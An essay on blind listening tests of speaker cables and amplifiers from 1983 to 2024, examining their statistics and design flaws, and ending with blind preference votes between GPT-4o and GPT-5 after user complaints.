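The difference may not have been specific to Monster Cable. Greenhill's article attributes it to the 0.16-decibel difference in level, because a 0.04-decibel variation in frequency response is much less likely to be audible. Yaniger also states that some people can detect 0.1 decibel. Greenhill did not test this explanation by repeating the comparison with the levels matched. If the explanation is right, the three could have got the same result with lamp cord by turning the volume up very slightly, or by moving the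 amplifier closer and using a shorter cord, since 11 feet of the lamp cord has about the same resistance as 30 feet of Monster Cable.

The article also predicts that tests with 6-foot cables would probably have found no audible differences. Its own figures make that doubtful, because speakers would play about 0.36 decibel quieter through six feet of the thin wire, which has a resistance of 0.36 ohms, than through six feet of Monster Cable. That is more than twice the difference that three people had apparently heard.

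With choral music, no listener could tell Monster Cable from lamp cord in at least 12 of 15 trials, the score needed for a hit, and the panel's total was not statistically significant either. Fifteen trials give little power to detect a slight difference. If the three listeners who had succeeded with noise each had a 70 per cent chance of being right on any music trial, all three would still score below 12 about a third of the time.

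The thin wire also served, unintentionally, as a control. It was 1.7 decibels quieter than Monster Cable and had dips in its response, yet eight of the eleven listeners failed to reach 12 when it was played with the same music. A test that fails to detect a difference of that size in most people cannot rule out an audible difference a tenth as large. For buyers, though, the same figures are reassuring. If most of these enthusiasts could not reliably hear 1.7 decibels in choral music while trying hard to, a difference of 0.16 decibel is unlikely to affect anyone's enjoyment.

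One panelist, whom the article calls J, stood out by averaging 12.7 out of 15, or 76 right answers in 90 trials. Even if he got all 30 trials in the two easy comparisons right, he must have got at least 46 of the other 60 right, which someone guessing would do about once in 47,000 attempts. J could plainly hear small differences, although he too scored below 12 when comparing Monster Cable with lamp cord using music.

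### Who wrote the conclusion

The published article concluded that lamp cord and Monster Cable are "indistinguishable from each other with music", and that thick, expensive wires offer "little advantage besides pride of ownership". Stereophile (1983), which had obtained the manuscript, reported that Stereo Review's editors had written this ending. In his own version, which was three times as long, Greenhill called it striking that the panel had "accurately heard and named speaker cables in 5 out of 6 comparisons", and described the listeners as exhausted but pleased to have heard real differences.

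Stereophile complained that the magazine's editors had counted only the comparisons in which the panel was right at least 75 per cent of the time. Greenhill had also counted those in which the panel's total was below 75 per cent but still too high to be luck. Stereophile did not accuse the magazine of altering data.

A significant total is evidence that somebody heard a difference, while the 75 per cent rule tests whether the difference was easy to hear. According to Sound & Vision, the magazine applied the rule to the panel, which needed 124 right answers out of 165 for the difference to count as audible. Suppose three of the eleven listeners could hear a difference perfectly and the other eight guessed. Their expected total would be 45 plus 60, or 105, and the magazine would count the difference as inaudible. Stereophile was right on this point, because such a rule will nearly always miss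 a minority who can hear the difference.

The magazine set its other threshold too low. It treated 91 right answers out of 165 as significant at the 0.05 level, but eleven people guessing would get at least 91 about 11 per cent of the time. The correct threshold is 94. The error could affect the count of five significant comparisons out of six only if one of the totals was from 91 to 93.

Greenhill's manuscript also blurred the difference between two results. He wrote that listeners could reliably pick out both Monster Cable and the thin wire in blind trials, but all eleven heard a difference with the thin wire, while only three heard one between Monster Cable and lamp cord, and only with noise. Stereophile placed the difference between Monster Cable and lamp cord "right at the edge of audibility", but praised the panel for telling "very similar cables" apart even after the tester had matched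 their resistances. In fact, the matched comparison involved the thin wire, which had twenty times the resistance of Monster Cable, and the attenuator matched only their loudness.

Greenhill had approved the edited text under pressure and came to regret it. Some manufacturers stopped speaking to him. In 2018 he told Sound & Vision that he had wanted to say the test "wasn't a fair judge of all cables", but showed that people could hear level differences due to a cable's size. That summary is better than either of the 1983 versions. Monster Cable was ordinary stranded copper, only thicker, so the test provided little evidence about more exotic designs. One panelist compared Monster Cable blind with two more expensive cables and scored no better than chance, but he was one listener, and the article calls it a quick test.

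### A ballroom in New York, 1991

In October 1991 the Audio Engineering Society's convention in New York included a three-hour workshop called "New Cable Designs: Innovation or Consumer Fraud?" Its organizer, Dan Dugan, belonged to several skeptics' societies, and the panel included an official from the city's Department of Consumer Affairs. The detailed account is a Stereophile article that compares the event to McCarthyism, so its descriptions of people's motives call for caution. Its description of the set-up, which quotes tape recordings of the session, is more useful.

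Dugan compared 10-foot lengths of an audiophile cable from the manufacturer MIT with generic 12-gauge wire. The ballroom seated about 400. The speakers stood on four-foot tables, and many people sat left of the left speaker or right of the right one, where they could hardly judge a stereo image. During the first round, in which the audience knew which cable was playing, the panelists' live microphones picked up the music, and the hall's loudspeakers replayed it, delayed and coloured. When someone objected, Dugan replied, "Let's consider it part of the reverberation of the room." About half the audience nevertheless reported a difference between the cables.

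The microphones probably did not affect the blind trials, although they are the best-remembered fault. Stereophile reports that Dugan repeated the open comparison with the microphones switched off before the blind part began.

Clark, who ran the blind part, started with two demonstration trials of the MIT cable against 30-gauge wire, which is not much thicker than a hair. Almost everyone heard the considerable drop in loudness, and Dugan took this as proof that the room and the method were adequate. But this crude control showed only that people in the room could hear a gross difference, and nobody claimed that the MIT cable differed grossly from 12-gauge wire. Clark also declined to repeat the same passage of music for each source because it would take too long. Nousaine's listener later showed how much repeating a short passage can help, so this omission alone could have hidden a small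 difference.

After the first real trial, a man stood up and shouted that the test was a joke. Dugan called for a show of hands on whether to stop, judged the room evenly divided, and ran two more trials. According to Stereophile, Dugan then revealed that a panelist, Fred Davis, had answered by flipping a coin and got all three right.

The audience laughed, but the coin showed the test's main weakness. Three trials were too few to settle whether the MIT cable sounded different, even with better seats and silent microphones. A guesser has a one in eight chance of getting all three right, so no individual could have produced a significant score, and about 50 of 400 guessers would be expected to score perfectly. The large audience could not make up for the small number of trials, because the answers were no more independent than those at Meyer's group session in Boston. Stereophile gives no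 totals for the audience.

Clark mentioned in his own talk that the criterion for accepting a difference as audible had moved from 0.05 to 0.01. Stereophile called this moving the goalposts. A strict criterion makes sense when many people take many tests, but it reduces the test's power. In a 16-trial test, it raises the pass mark from 12 to 14, and a listener with a true success rate of 70 per cent then has only a 10 per cent chance of passing, down from 45 per cent.

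### Randi's million dollars

James Randi, a stage magician who investigated paranormal claims, had a standing offer of a million dollars for anyone who could prove one. In 2007, after reading an enthusiastic review of Pear Anjou speaker cables, which cost about $7,200 for a 12-foot set, he extended the offer to anyone who could hear the difference between them and Monster Cable. He named a Transparent-brand cable costing more than $40,000 as an alternative to the Pear.

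Michael Fremer, a reviewer whom Randi had already publicly mocked, accepted. Randi's reasons come only from Fremer's hostile account in Stereophile. In that account, Randi suggested a dry run first because the challenger would have to pay for the testing. Fremer asked Pear to lend him a set of cables. He also offered to use his own TARA Labs cables, whose sound he knew, and Randi agreed, provided his advisers did not object, but Pear then withdrew.

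Randi announced Pear's withdrawal on his website, called Fremer a "blowhard" who would never have taken the test, and declared the matter closed. Fremer thought Randi was using Pear's withdrawal to back out himself, because the offer of the TARA cables was still open. Randi denied having written that Fremer had pulled out. He said his advisers had rejected the TARA cables because Fremer might have altered them or added a signal that only he could recognize. Fremer thought this absurd, and pointed out that he could have done the same to the Pear or Transparent cables. Fremer writes that Randi later ruled out the Transparent cable too, saying that the electrical network in series with its wire made it a component rather than a cable.

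Both of Randi's technical objections have some merit. A small hidden resistor would make a cable quieter, and a network can act as a filter that changes the tonal balance. People can hear either change if it is large enough. But the testers could have bought the cables from a shop, measured them and matched the levels. If Fremer's account is accurate, Randi had proposed the Transparent cable himself, so ruling it out also changed the terms of the challenge.

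No listening took place, so the episode is not evidence about cables or Fremer's hearing. Even a completed test would have been poor at detecting subtle differences. A sponsor with a million dollars at stake needs a pass mark that guessers almost never reach, and most people who can hear only a slight difference would fail to reach it too.

### Copper, mud and a banana

In 2024 Michael Mardis invited members of the hobbyist forum diyAudio to compare music he had sent through copper wire, wet mud and a banana. Mardis, a retired audio and video engineer, moderates the forum under the name Pano. Tangermann's *In Blind Test, Audiophiles Unable to Tell Difference Between Sound Signal Run* traces the test's later fame to the website Headphonesty, which rediscovered it in early 2026. Technology sites around the world then covered it.

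Mardis prepared 30-second excerpts in several genres, each in four versions. One was the original file from the CD. For the other three, he played the file out of an inexpensive audio interface and recorded it back through 180 centimetres of ordinary professional copper cable, 20 centimetres of mud, or 13 centimetres of banana. The mud and banana circuits also contained 120 centimetres of copper wire, with American pennies soldered on as probes. He corrected the levels and gave each file a coded name. Members could listen on any equipment for as long as they liked, and could use analysis software if they disclosed it. They then told him by private message which version they thought was which.

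These were interconnects, which carry a small signal from one piece of equipment to the next, not speaker cables. The same formula for the loss applies, but the load is very different. Creative Bloq's *Audiophiles! What's the difference between mud, a banana and audio cables?* gives the resistance as about 5,100 ohms for the banana and 33,000 for the mud. Between an amplifier and an 8-ohm speaker, the banana would cut the level by 56 decibels, making the sound nearly inaudible. With an input of, say, 100,000 ohms, the banana would cut the level by less than half a decibel and the mud by about 2.5, which a volume adjustment can restore. Mardis measured a flat frequency response for all but one of the versions, which deviated slightly. The result is therefore less strange than it looks, and the measurements explain it better than the listening scores do.

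The scores were low. Tom's Hardware's *In a blind test, audiophiles couldn't tell the difference between audio signals* counted 6 correct answers among 43 guesses. With four versions to choose from, a guesser is right a quarter of the time and would average 10.75 out of 43. The chance of getting six or fewer is

$$P(K\le 6)=\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{43}{k}\left(\tfrac14\right)^k\left(\tfrac34\right)^{43-k}=0.061,$$

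so the score is low even for guessing, though not remarkably so. The formula treats the 43 guesses as independent, which they were not if people labelled all four versions of an excerpt, since one wrong label then forces another. For random labelling of whole sets, the chance of so low a score is closer to one in ten.

There is some doubt about what counted as correct. Gizmodo's *Audiophiles Fail to Hear Difference in Signal Passed Through Copper Cable, Banana* describes the six as having identified either the original or the copper version. If either answer had counted, a guesser would have been right half the time and would have scored six or fewer less than once in a million attempts. The one-in-four reading is therefore much more plausible.

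The group would have needed 17 right answers to show that it was doing better than guessing. It got six, which is fair evidence that these people could not reliably name the versions. But naming them tests recognition rather than discrimination, and participants had no labelled example of mud or banana to refer to. Krueger's club made the same mistake with its first, single-button comparator. A listener could hear clearly that two files differed, decide that the duller one was the mud when it was the copper, and score nothing for a difference he had heard. Gizmodo mentions that at least one member consistently preferred the banana. If he did so over enough excerpts, he could tell it from the others, but he got no credit for that under this scoring.

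The files may also have differed in ways unrelated to mud or fruit. SlashGear's *Audiophiles Can't Hear The Difference Between Copper Wires And A Banana* examined the four versions of a Nirvana song and found that one appeared to be in mono and another was slightly out of sync with the rest. Such faults could have helped an attentive listener tell the versions apart even if the conductors made no audible difference. The test also had few participants. According to a reader's comment on Slashdot's *Blind Listening Test Finds Audiophiles Unable To Distinguish Copper Cable* (2026), each piece of music received one to four responses.

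The news reports often claimed more than Mardis had tested. Tangermann's headline refers to "an Expensive Cable", but the test included no expensive cable. Gadget Review's *What Happened When Audiophiles Tested $200 Cables Against… Bananas* made the same mistake in its title and reported 43 guesses as 43 participants. Mardis's test is still decent evidence against an obvious difference. He had expected the mud to sound "perfectly awful", and if it had, even a handful of people with no reference would have picked it out.

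He has since put a better test online. Wilkinson describes it in *Home Theater Geeks 527 Transcript* as an ABX test in which the listener chooses a material, such as mud, and compares that version with the original. A listener who scored 16 out of 16 would show that the two recordings differ audibly, without needing to know how mud should sound.

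## Amplifiers in the magazine tests of 1987 and 1989

An amplifier can alter a loudspeaker's tonal balance in the same way as a thin cable, because its output impedance acts like a resistance in series with the speaker. Most transistor amplifiers have too little output impedance for this to matter, but many tube amplifiers have enough. Both sides accept that people can hear such a change if it is large enough. They disagree about whether amplifiers can sound different when their measurements are alike while driving the same speaker.

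### Clark's 25 listeners

For its January issue, Stereo Review (1987) asked David Clark to test whether people could tell amplifiers apart when the designs and prices differed as much as possible. The most expensive was a pair of Futterman OTL-1 tube amplifiers at $12,000, and the cheapest was a Pioneer receiver at $220. The others were a Mark Levinson at $2,000, a Counterpoint that combined tubes and transistors at $995, an NAD at $548 and a Hafler at $320. Clark matched the levels to within 0.05 decibel. He used Magnepan speakers and an expensive turntable, preamplifier and cables so that nobody could blame the rest of the system.

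Fifteen of the listeners were "Believers", who thought amplifiers sounded different, and ten were "Skeptics". They first listened to the amplifiers openly for about an hour, and nearly all, Skeptics included, thought they heard differences. They described the Futterman as having the "greatest depth" and the Pioneer as "blurry" and "constricted". Before the blind trials, 22 of the 25 signed a form accepting that the conditions were good enough to reveal audible differences. The listeners then chose which amplifiers and recordings to compare. Most of the trials used the ABX comparator in runs of 16, but eight Believers also did five trials each in which an operator swapped the cables by hand.

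| Amplifiers | Correct answers | Share correct | Probability by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint and NAD | 30 of 48 | 63% | 0.056 |
| Futterman and Hafler | 28 of 48 | 58% | 0.156 |
| Futterman and Pioneer | 114 of 212 | 54% | 0.151 |
| Futterman and Levinson | 106 of 204 | 52% | 0.312 |
| Hafler and NAD | 63 of 128 | 49% | over 0.5 |
| Levinson and Hafler | 40 of 84 | 48% | over 0.5 |
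| Futterman and NAD | 14 of 32 | 44% | over 0.5 |
| Pioneer and Levinson | 4 of 16 | 25% | over 0.5 |

Stereo Review reported 388 correct answers out of 772, but the scores in its tables add up to 399, or 51.7 per cent. The mistake doesn't change the conclusion, because a panel that was guessing would get 399 or more right about 18 per cent of the time. The Skeptics did slightly better than the Believers, with 52.5 per cent against 50.6.

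Listeners had the highest share of correct answers when comparing the Counterpoint and the NAD, but this result is hard to interpret. Their 30 correct answers are listed under three Believers in one of the magazine's tables and apparently under a single listener in another. The Counterpoint then blew up, so nobody could repeat the comparison. With eight pairs of amplifiers, chance would produce at least one result this good more than a third of the time.

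At one point the listeners began to answer very quickly. Somebody asked about the phase of the connections, and Clark found that it was wrong. After he corrected it, the listeners went back to straining for clues. So the system could reveal a wiring fault, although the magazine doesn't report the scores from before the correction.

The magazine concluded that there were "no audible differences to be heard" between these amplifiers under these conditions, and that any differences were too small to justify choosing one amplifier over another. Clark was more careful. In a note printed alongside, he wrote that random scores can never prove that all amplifiers sound alike. He had taken the same position in his exchange with Leventhal the year before.

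The result is fairly strong evidence about the panel's average. With 772 trials, 410 right answers would have been significant, and a panel that was truly right 55 per cent of the time would have reached that in about six tests out of seven. But the test was poor at finding individuals who could hear a difference, especially among those who claimed they could. Eight of the ten Skeptics answered 48 trials each, while 13 of the 15 Believers answered 21 or fewer. With 21 trials, a listener needed 15 right answers to pass, so a Believer who was truly right 70 per cent of the time would have had only a 55 per cent chance of passing.

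### The wrong loudspeaker and other objections

Harvey Rosenberg, whose company made the Futterman amplifier, complained about the speakers in a letter that Stereophile published as *Why Amplifiers Sound the Same*. He wrote that he had told Clark not to use the 4-ohm Magnepans for critical listening because they were an improper load for the OTL-1, and had suggested the MartinLogan CLS instead. He also objected that Clark had not measured how the amplifiers' outputs differed with the Magnepans, tested the panel's hearing or described the room's acoustics.

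If the Magnepans were a bad match for the Futterman, it should have been easier to identify, because an amplifier distorts more when it has trouble driving its load. The mismatch also wouldn't explain why the Pioneer receiver sounded the same. Clark chose the Magnepans partly because their low impedance and low efficiency make an amplifier work hard, which might expose a weakness.

Rosenberg could have made a better argument from the same complaint. According to Clark, the Magnepans were not a highly reactive load. If a speaker's impedance stays fairly constant, an amplifier's output impedance reduces the level of all frequencies about equally, and level matching removes the difference. With an electrostatic speaker such as the CLS, whose impedance varies widely, the same amplifier would also have changed the tonal balance. Clark's choice of speaker may therefore have reduced the difference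 that engineers would most expect people to hear.

Holt found it laughable that listeners could not tell the Pioneer from the Futterman. In Stereophile's *Blind Leading Deaf*, he objected that such tests use a cross-section of audiophiles instead of people who have shown they can hear differences, and that they put listeners under pressure in an unfamiliar room with unfamiliar speakers. The first objection is reasonable, since averaging can hide the results of a few good listeners. The second is weaker here, because Clark's listeners had an hour to get used to the system and could bring their own records.

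Before Bob Carver's visit, Holt had described the difference between Carver's amplifier and the tube amplifier it imitated as "dramatic". When he compared them again, first informally and then blind, he could hardly hear any difference. He got four of the five blind trials right, a score that someone guessing would equal or beat nearly one time in five. He took this as a sign that blind tests impair hearing, but he had already stopped hearing the difference during about an hour of informal listening before the blind trials began.

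He proposed sealing three amplifiers in identical black boxes, with added weights and heaters so that nobody could recognize one by its weight or heat. Volunteers would live with each box and write a review of it. This would have been a good test of whether reviewers describe the same amplifier in the same way when they don't know what it is. Holt declined to organize it, saying that people like him already knew the outcome.

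Edward Rothstein, in *The Stereo Review Controversy*, argued that switching between bursts of sound relies on short-term memory, whereas we get to know a sound over a long time and many contexts. He compared the test to being led blindfolded into a hall and asked whether it was the old Carnegie Hall or the rebuilt one. He also thought it significant that the Skeptics had heard differences in the open session. But that session can't support his argument, because the listeners knew which amplifier was playing, and the blind trials tested whether this knowledge had influenced them.

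Rothstein had used one amplifier for more than a year and owned another for several years, and he wrote that the two "could not be more different in texture and impact". If so, he should have been able to tell them apart in a blind test at home, at his own pace. He was right that one listener who could do this would disprove a general claim that amplifiers sound alike.

### Fremer's five out of five

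Michael Fremer, who later accepted Randi's cable challenge, tried to be that listener. As he tells it in Stereophile's *A "Golden Ear" or a "Lucky Coin"?* (1989), he told Clark in June 1988 that he could hear differences between amplifiers, and that anyone who couldn't should not review them. Clark answered that the claim was groundless unless Fremer could demonstrate it in a double-blind test. Fremer then helped set one up for the Audio Engineering Society's convention in Los Angeles that November.

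About 130 people compared Crown, Threshold and VTL amplifiers in pairs and said whether the amplifier had changed. According to Atkinson, the group as a whole did no better than chance, but Fremer was right on all five of his trials and also named the amplifiers correctly on four of them. Atkinson got four out of five. When he pointed out that this made nine out of ten between them, he was told that they were "lucky coins" who wouldn't do as well a second time.

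Someone who is guessing has a 1 in 32 chance of getting five out of five, so about four of the 130 people should have done so by luck, and about 24 should have got at least four. Adding Atkinson's score to Fremer's proves little, because two good scores picked from a crowd afterwards can make an impressive total even if everyone was guessing.

Fremer's score deserves more credit than that of an unknown high scorer, because he had said beforehand that he could hear the differences. The relevant probability is therefore his own chance of getting that score by guessing, which was 1 in 32, or 0.031, and meets the usual standard for significance. The amplifiers he named also count in his favour, although the test did not ask him to name them. But five trials are very few, and a longer retest would have shown whether he was lucky. Fremer ruled one out in his letter, saying he would never again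 take part in a double-blind test run by the society.

Even a perfect score in a retest would not have settled the dispute, because Fremer could have achieved it just by noticing the VTL's altered tonal balance. The Infinity speakers were difficult to drive. With them, the Crown's output was down 2 decibels at 20 kilohertz, and the VTL, a tube amplifier, departed further from a flat response. Clark corrected the Crown with an equalizer and wanted to do the same for the VTL, but its maker, David Manley, refused because that would be a test of equalizers. Manley was right if the aim was to find out whether people could hear the difference between the amplifiers as sold, but Clark needed the equalizer to find out whether they could hear anything besides frequency response.

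### The show in San Mateo

Atkinson repeated the test on a larger scale at Stereophile's hi-fi show in San Mateo, California, in April 1989. Stereophile compared a $750 Adcom transistor amplifier with a $4,900 pair of VTL tube amplifiers, using B&W 801 speakers. In eight sessions, 505 visitors each heard seven recordings twice and said whether the amplifier had changed between the two playings.

Stereophile's *Blind Listening* says that Atkinson matched the amplifiers' levels with a 1 kilohertz tone. An operator behind a curtain unplugged and reconnected both amplifiers every time, whether or not he was switching between them. The test was single-blind because the operator knew which amplifier was playing, but the listeners couldn't see him. They could see Atkinson, who didn't know which was playing. Each session began with two practice comparisons in which Atkinson named the amplifiers.

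The room was a poor place to listen for small differences. It held about 55 people comfortably, but more squeezed in and stood or sat on the floor. Sound also came through from the exhibit next door.

Stereophile counted 1,846 right answers out of 3,530, or 52.3 per cent. Atkinson put the probability of scoring that well by guessing at about 0.001, and concluded that there was a small but real audible difference between the amplifiers. The exact probability is 0.0034, which is still small enough to look convincing.

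### Correcting for response bias

Both calculations assume that a guesser is right half the time. That holds for an ABX test with random assignment, but in this test the amplifier changed on 30 of the 56 presentations, so anyone inclined to answer "different" had an advantage. Stereophile's publisher, Larry Archibald, suspected that the listeners were hearing differences whether or not there were any. Atkinson replied in Stereophile that this couldn't have raised the score, because someone who always answered "different" would be right only half the time. But that person would have been right 53.6 per cent of the time, which is better than the listeners did.

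Stereophile's *Listening tests & statistics*, a set of readers' letters, includes a table of the answers:

| Answer | Amplifier changed | Amplifier unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| "Different" | 1,218 | 1,010 |
| "Same" | 674 | 628 |
| Total | 1,892 | 1,638 |

If people answer "different" with probability *d*, whatever they hear, their expected share of right answers is

$$\frac{1892\,d+1638\,(1-d)}{3530}.$$

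Listeners answered "different" 62 per cent of the time even when the amplifier had not changed. With *d* = 0.62, the formula gives 50.9 per cent, so bias could account for nearly two fifths of the apparent success.

Kevin Willoughby, one of the readers who worked this out, tested whether the remainder was significant. The chi-squared statistic compares the observed number of right and wrong answers with the numbers expected from biased guessing:

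$$\chi^2=\sum\frac{(\text{observed}-\text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}.$$

The chi-squared statistic has to reach 3.84 to be significant at the 0.05 level. Willoughby reported 3.16 in Stereophile's *Listening tests & discerning listeners*, and the exact counts give about 3.0. He concluded that the results were "most likely" due to biased guessing. That conclusion is too strong, because a non-significant result means only that biased guessing could plausibly have produced the score.

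A more direct way to correct for bias is to compare two rates. The hit rate is how often listeners answered "different" when the amplifier had changed, and the false-alarm rate is how often they gave that answer when it had not:

$$\text{hit rate}=\frac{1218}{1892}=64.4\%,\qquad \text{false-alarm rate}=\frac{1010}{1638}=61.7\%.$$

People who always answer "different" have a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100 per cent, and people who toss a coin have 50 per cent for both. Only people who can hear the change have a higher hit rate than false-alarm rate. In this test the hit rate was 2.7 percentage points higher. With equal numbers of changed and unchanged trials, the listeners would have been right 51.4 per cent of the time.

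Psychologists often express the gap as *d′*, the difference between the two rates after converting each to standard deviations on a normal curve. A listener who cannot hear the change scores zero, however biased their guesses, and here *d′* is 0.07. If listeners heard the change on some trials and guessed with the same bias on the rest, they heard it on about 7 per cent of the trials where it occurred.

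Even this gap may be due to chance. Comparing the two rates gives a chi-squared of 2.8, which again falls short of 3.84. But chi-squared also counts gaps in the opposite direction, with more false alarms than hits. Biased guessers would produce a gap this large in favour of hits about 5 per cent of the time. Burstein reached a similar figure, 0.0555, in Stereophile's *Listening tests*. In reply, Atkinson admitted his mistake about the unequal numbers but kept his conclusion, noting that the risk of a false positive was now one in 18 instead of one in 20.

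The true risk is probably higher, because these calculations treat the 3,530 answers as independent, although about 60 people heard each presentation together. Another reader, Paul Sanford, suspected that people who were unsure had been influenced by those around them. Stereophile's *An Amplifier Listening Test*, a critique published later, argued that the proper number of observations was 505, the number of listeners, because counting all seven of a person's answers was like letting people vote seven times. This is too strict, because the seven answers were about seven different presentations, and a person guessing on each provides seven separate observations.

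The bias is one of the clearest findings of the test. Atkinson had told the listeners to answer "same" if they heard no difference. If they had heard no differences and followed this instruction, there would have been almost no false alarms, but there were 1,010. Some may have ignored the instruction and guessed, but many probably believed they heard a change when the same amplifier had played the same music twice.

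The individual scores are weak evidence that some people could hear the change. Six listeners got all seven right and 37 got six right, while unbiased guessing would produce about four and 28. Burstein estimated that 5.5 per cent of the listeners could truly tell the amplifiers apart, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.5 to 10.9 per cent, but his adjustment for bias was rough and the lower limit is close to zero. In Stereophile, reader Ralph Gonzales made the most useful suggestion, to test the high scorers again.

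### What the listeners could have heard

Atkinson measured both amplifiers at the speaker terminals. The Adcom's response was almost flat. With the two set equal at 1 kilohertz, the VTL's output was as much as 1.5 decibels lower than the Adcom's around 80 hertz, 500 hertz and 16 kilohertz, and half a decibel higher in the upper midrange.

The formula for cables shows how this can happen. Suppose an amplifier has an output impedance of 1 ohm, and the speaker's impedance ranges from 4 to 20 ohms depending on frequency. The loss is 1.9 decibels at 4 ohms and 0.4 at 20, so the response varies by 1.5 decibels. With a transistor amplifier that has a tenth of that output impedance, the response would vary by less than 0.2 decibels.

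Differences of this size can be audible. In Greenhill's cable test, four of eleven listeners apparently heard dips of 1.25 decibels in pink noise. Such differences are harder to hear in music, but a few people in San Mateo could plausibly have heard a 1.5-decibel difference over broad bands. Because the levels were matched at 1 kilohertz, the VTL was also slightly quieter over much of the range, so some listeners may have noticed a difference in overall loudness, as Burstein pointed out.

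The original dispute would have remained open even if every listener had scored seven out of seven. Stanley Lipshitz and other engineers had said that when two amplifiers sound different, the cause is a simple error such as a difference in frequency response. The two amplifiers in the San Mateo test differed in this way, so these engineers would have predicted a positive result. Atkinson accepted that frequency response was part of the explanation for any success, and called the idea that there was more to it "conjecture". He planned to use amplifiers with identical output impedances the next time.

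### Eight listeners in a quieter room

*An Amplifier Listening Test* describes a second experiment, at Pomona College in California, with the same amplifier models. Eight people took the test, alone or in pairs, in a dim, carpeted room. They sat in good listening positions and could not see each other's answers. Three owned high-end equipment, and the other five worked in the building.

Each person heard eight pairs of excerpts, four with a change of amplifier and four without. Across the group, every recording appeared equally often in all four orders: Adcom then VTL, VTL then Adcom, Adcom twice, and VTL twice. This design prevented a bias toward "different" from raising the score. It also dealt with a problem in San Mateo, where some recordings may have made people more inclined to answer "different" whichever amplifiers were playing.

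One listener got all eight right, four got seven, and the other three got six, four and two. Together they got 48 out of 64 right, or 75 per cent. Stereophile gives the median as 84.4 per cent, a value interpolated within the group who scored seven. The ordinary median is seven out of eight, or 87.5 per cent.

The article reports a chi-squared of 90.14 but warns that this test is unstable and possibly untrustworthy with so few people. An alternative test put the probability of getting this result by chance well below 1 in 100. The binomial formula is simpler and gives people who are guessing about a 1 in 26,000 chance of getting 48 or more of 64 trials right. Luck is therefore a very poor explanation. A cue from the equipment is harder to rule out, because the article describes the wiring and seating in detail but does not say who worked the switches or whether the listeners could hear them.

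If there was no such cue, most of these listeners heard a difference that visitors to the show had largely missed. Stereophile's article says the most prominent difference was in the high frequencies, where the Adcom sometimes sounded ragged and sometimes just a little louder. It suggests that people and furniture blocked the treble in San Mateo, where the crowd sat close to the speakers.

That description fits a difference in frequency response, and the choice of speaker makes such a difference more likely. The experiment used the MartinLogan CLS, the electrostatic that Rosenberg had recommended to Clark. Such a speaker's impedance drops in the treble, so an amplifier with a high output impedance loses level there. As in San Mateo, the experimenters matched the amplifiers' levels only at 1 kilohertz, which would not correct a loss of treble. Their result is good evidence that people can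 tell these two amplifiers apart with these speakers, but it doesn't show that amplifiers with the same frequency response sound different.

The experiment also weakens the argument that blind tests with short excerpts prevent people from hearing differences. Five of the eight listeners scored at least seven out of eight in such a test, and most of the panel had no experience with expensive equipment.

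### Why Atkinson distrusted null results

In 1978 Atkinson took part in a blind test organized by the British reviewer Martin Colloms and could not tell a Quad 405 amplifier from a Naim or a TVA tube amplifier. The result convinced him that good amplifiers sounded alike, so he sold his Lecson amplifier, which he had been very happy with, and bought the much cheaper Quad. He later called this "the biggest mistake of my audiophile career" and came to believe that blind tests can conceal small but real differences.

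He learned less from the test than he thought at the time. By his account, it compared the Quad with the Naim and the TVA, not with his Lecson. Failing to tell the Quad from those two amplifiers is only indirect evidence about whether he could tell it from the Lecson, and a short test with one listener can easily miss a slight difference.

His later disappointment is also weak evidence that the test had misled him, because he knew which amplifier he owned. Expectation doesn't obviously explain the disappointment, since he bought the Quad believing it would sound as good as the Lecson. But he may have listened to the cheap Quad with some regret after giving up a more glamorous amplifier that he liked. The Quad could also have worked less well with his speakers for an ordinary electrical reason.

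Stereophile's article on the Pomona experiment nevertheless cites the story as a reason to think that long-term listening reveals faults that short tests miss. To test that explanation, Atkinson would have had to live with the Lecson and the Quad for weeks each, without knowing which one was playing.

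## GPT-4o against GPT-5 in blind votes after user complaints

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model most users of its chatbot ChatGPT had been using, with GPT-5. Many users complained that the new model was colder and worse. They could no longer put the same question to both models in ChatGPT, so they were comparing GPT-5 with their memory of GPT-4o. They were in much the same position as Atkinson with his two amplifiers. An anonymous developer soon set up a blind vote between the two models, and Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of AI models, ran a larger one.

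### What users objected to

Willison (2025) points out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that OpenAI gave no notice of the change. He quotes a user who relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay". Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes another, who said the model had helped with anxiety and depression.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the next day to restore GPT-4o for subscribers. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, he also blamed a fault in the software that picks a model for each question, which had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" for part of launch day. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, all paying users had GPT-4o back by 12 August. Three days later, OpenAI made GPT-5's default tone warmer because users had found it "too reserved and professional". It remained unclear whether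 people would like GPT-5's answers less than GPT-4o's if they did not know which model had written them.

A blind vote could test only part of the complaint. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 #Keep4o posts from 381 accounts. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work. Others objected to losing the choice: "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The person who wrote that could choose GPT-5 in every round of a blind vote and still have the same complaint. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined about 57,000 posts and found slightly more about OpenAI's response and trust in the company than about experiences with the model.

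OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, and gave as one reason that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Only paying users could choose it, so if the figure is a share of all users, it understates the model's popularity among those with access. Similar complaints have followed later changes. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports that users called its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. People may prefer the model they are used to, which is one reason to compare models with the names hidden.

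### An anonymous developer's voting site

The developer, who posts on X as @flowersslop, built a site where visitors saw two answers to the same prompt, one from each model, and voted for the one they preferred. Visitors voted in 5, 10 or 20 rounds, as they chose, and then learned which model they had favoured. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that the prompts ranged from creative writing to technical problems.

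The developer used gpt-5-chat, a version of GPT-5 that answers without first working through hidden reasoning. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 switched automatically between versions, so some of the people complaining had probably seen answers from versions other than gpt-5-chat. Scale AI, which ranks models by users' votes, was surprised by how differently gpt-5-chat and the version named gpt-5 performed.

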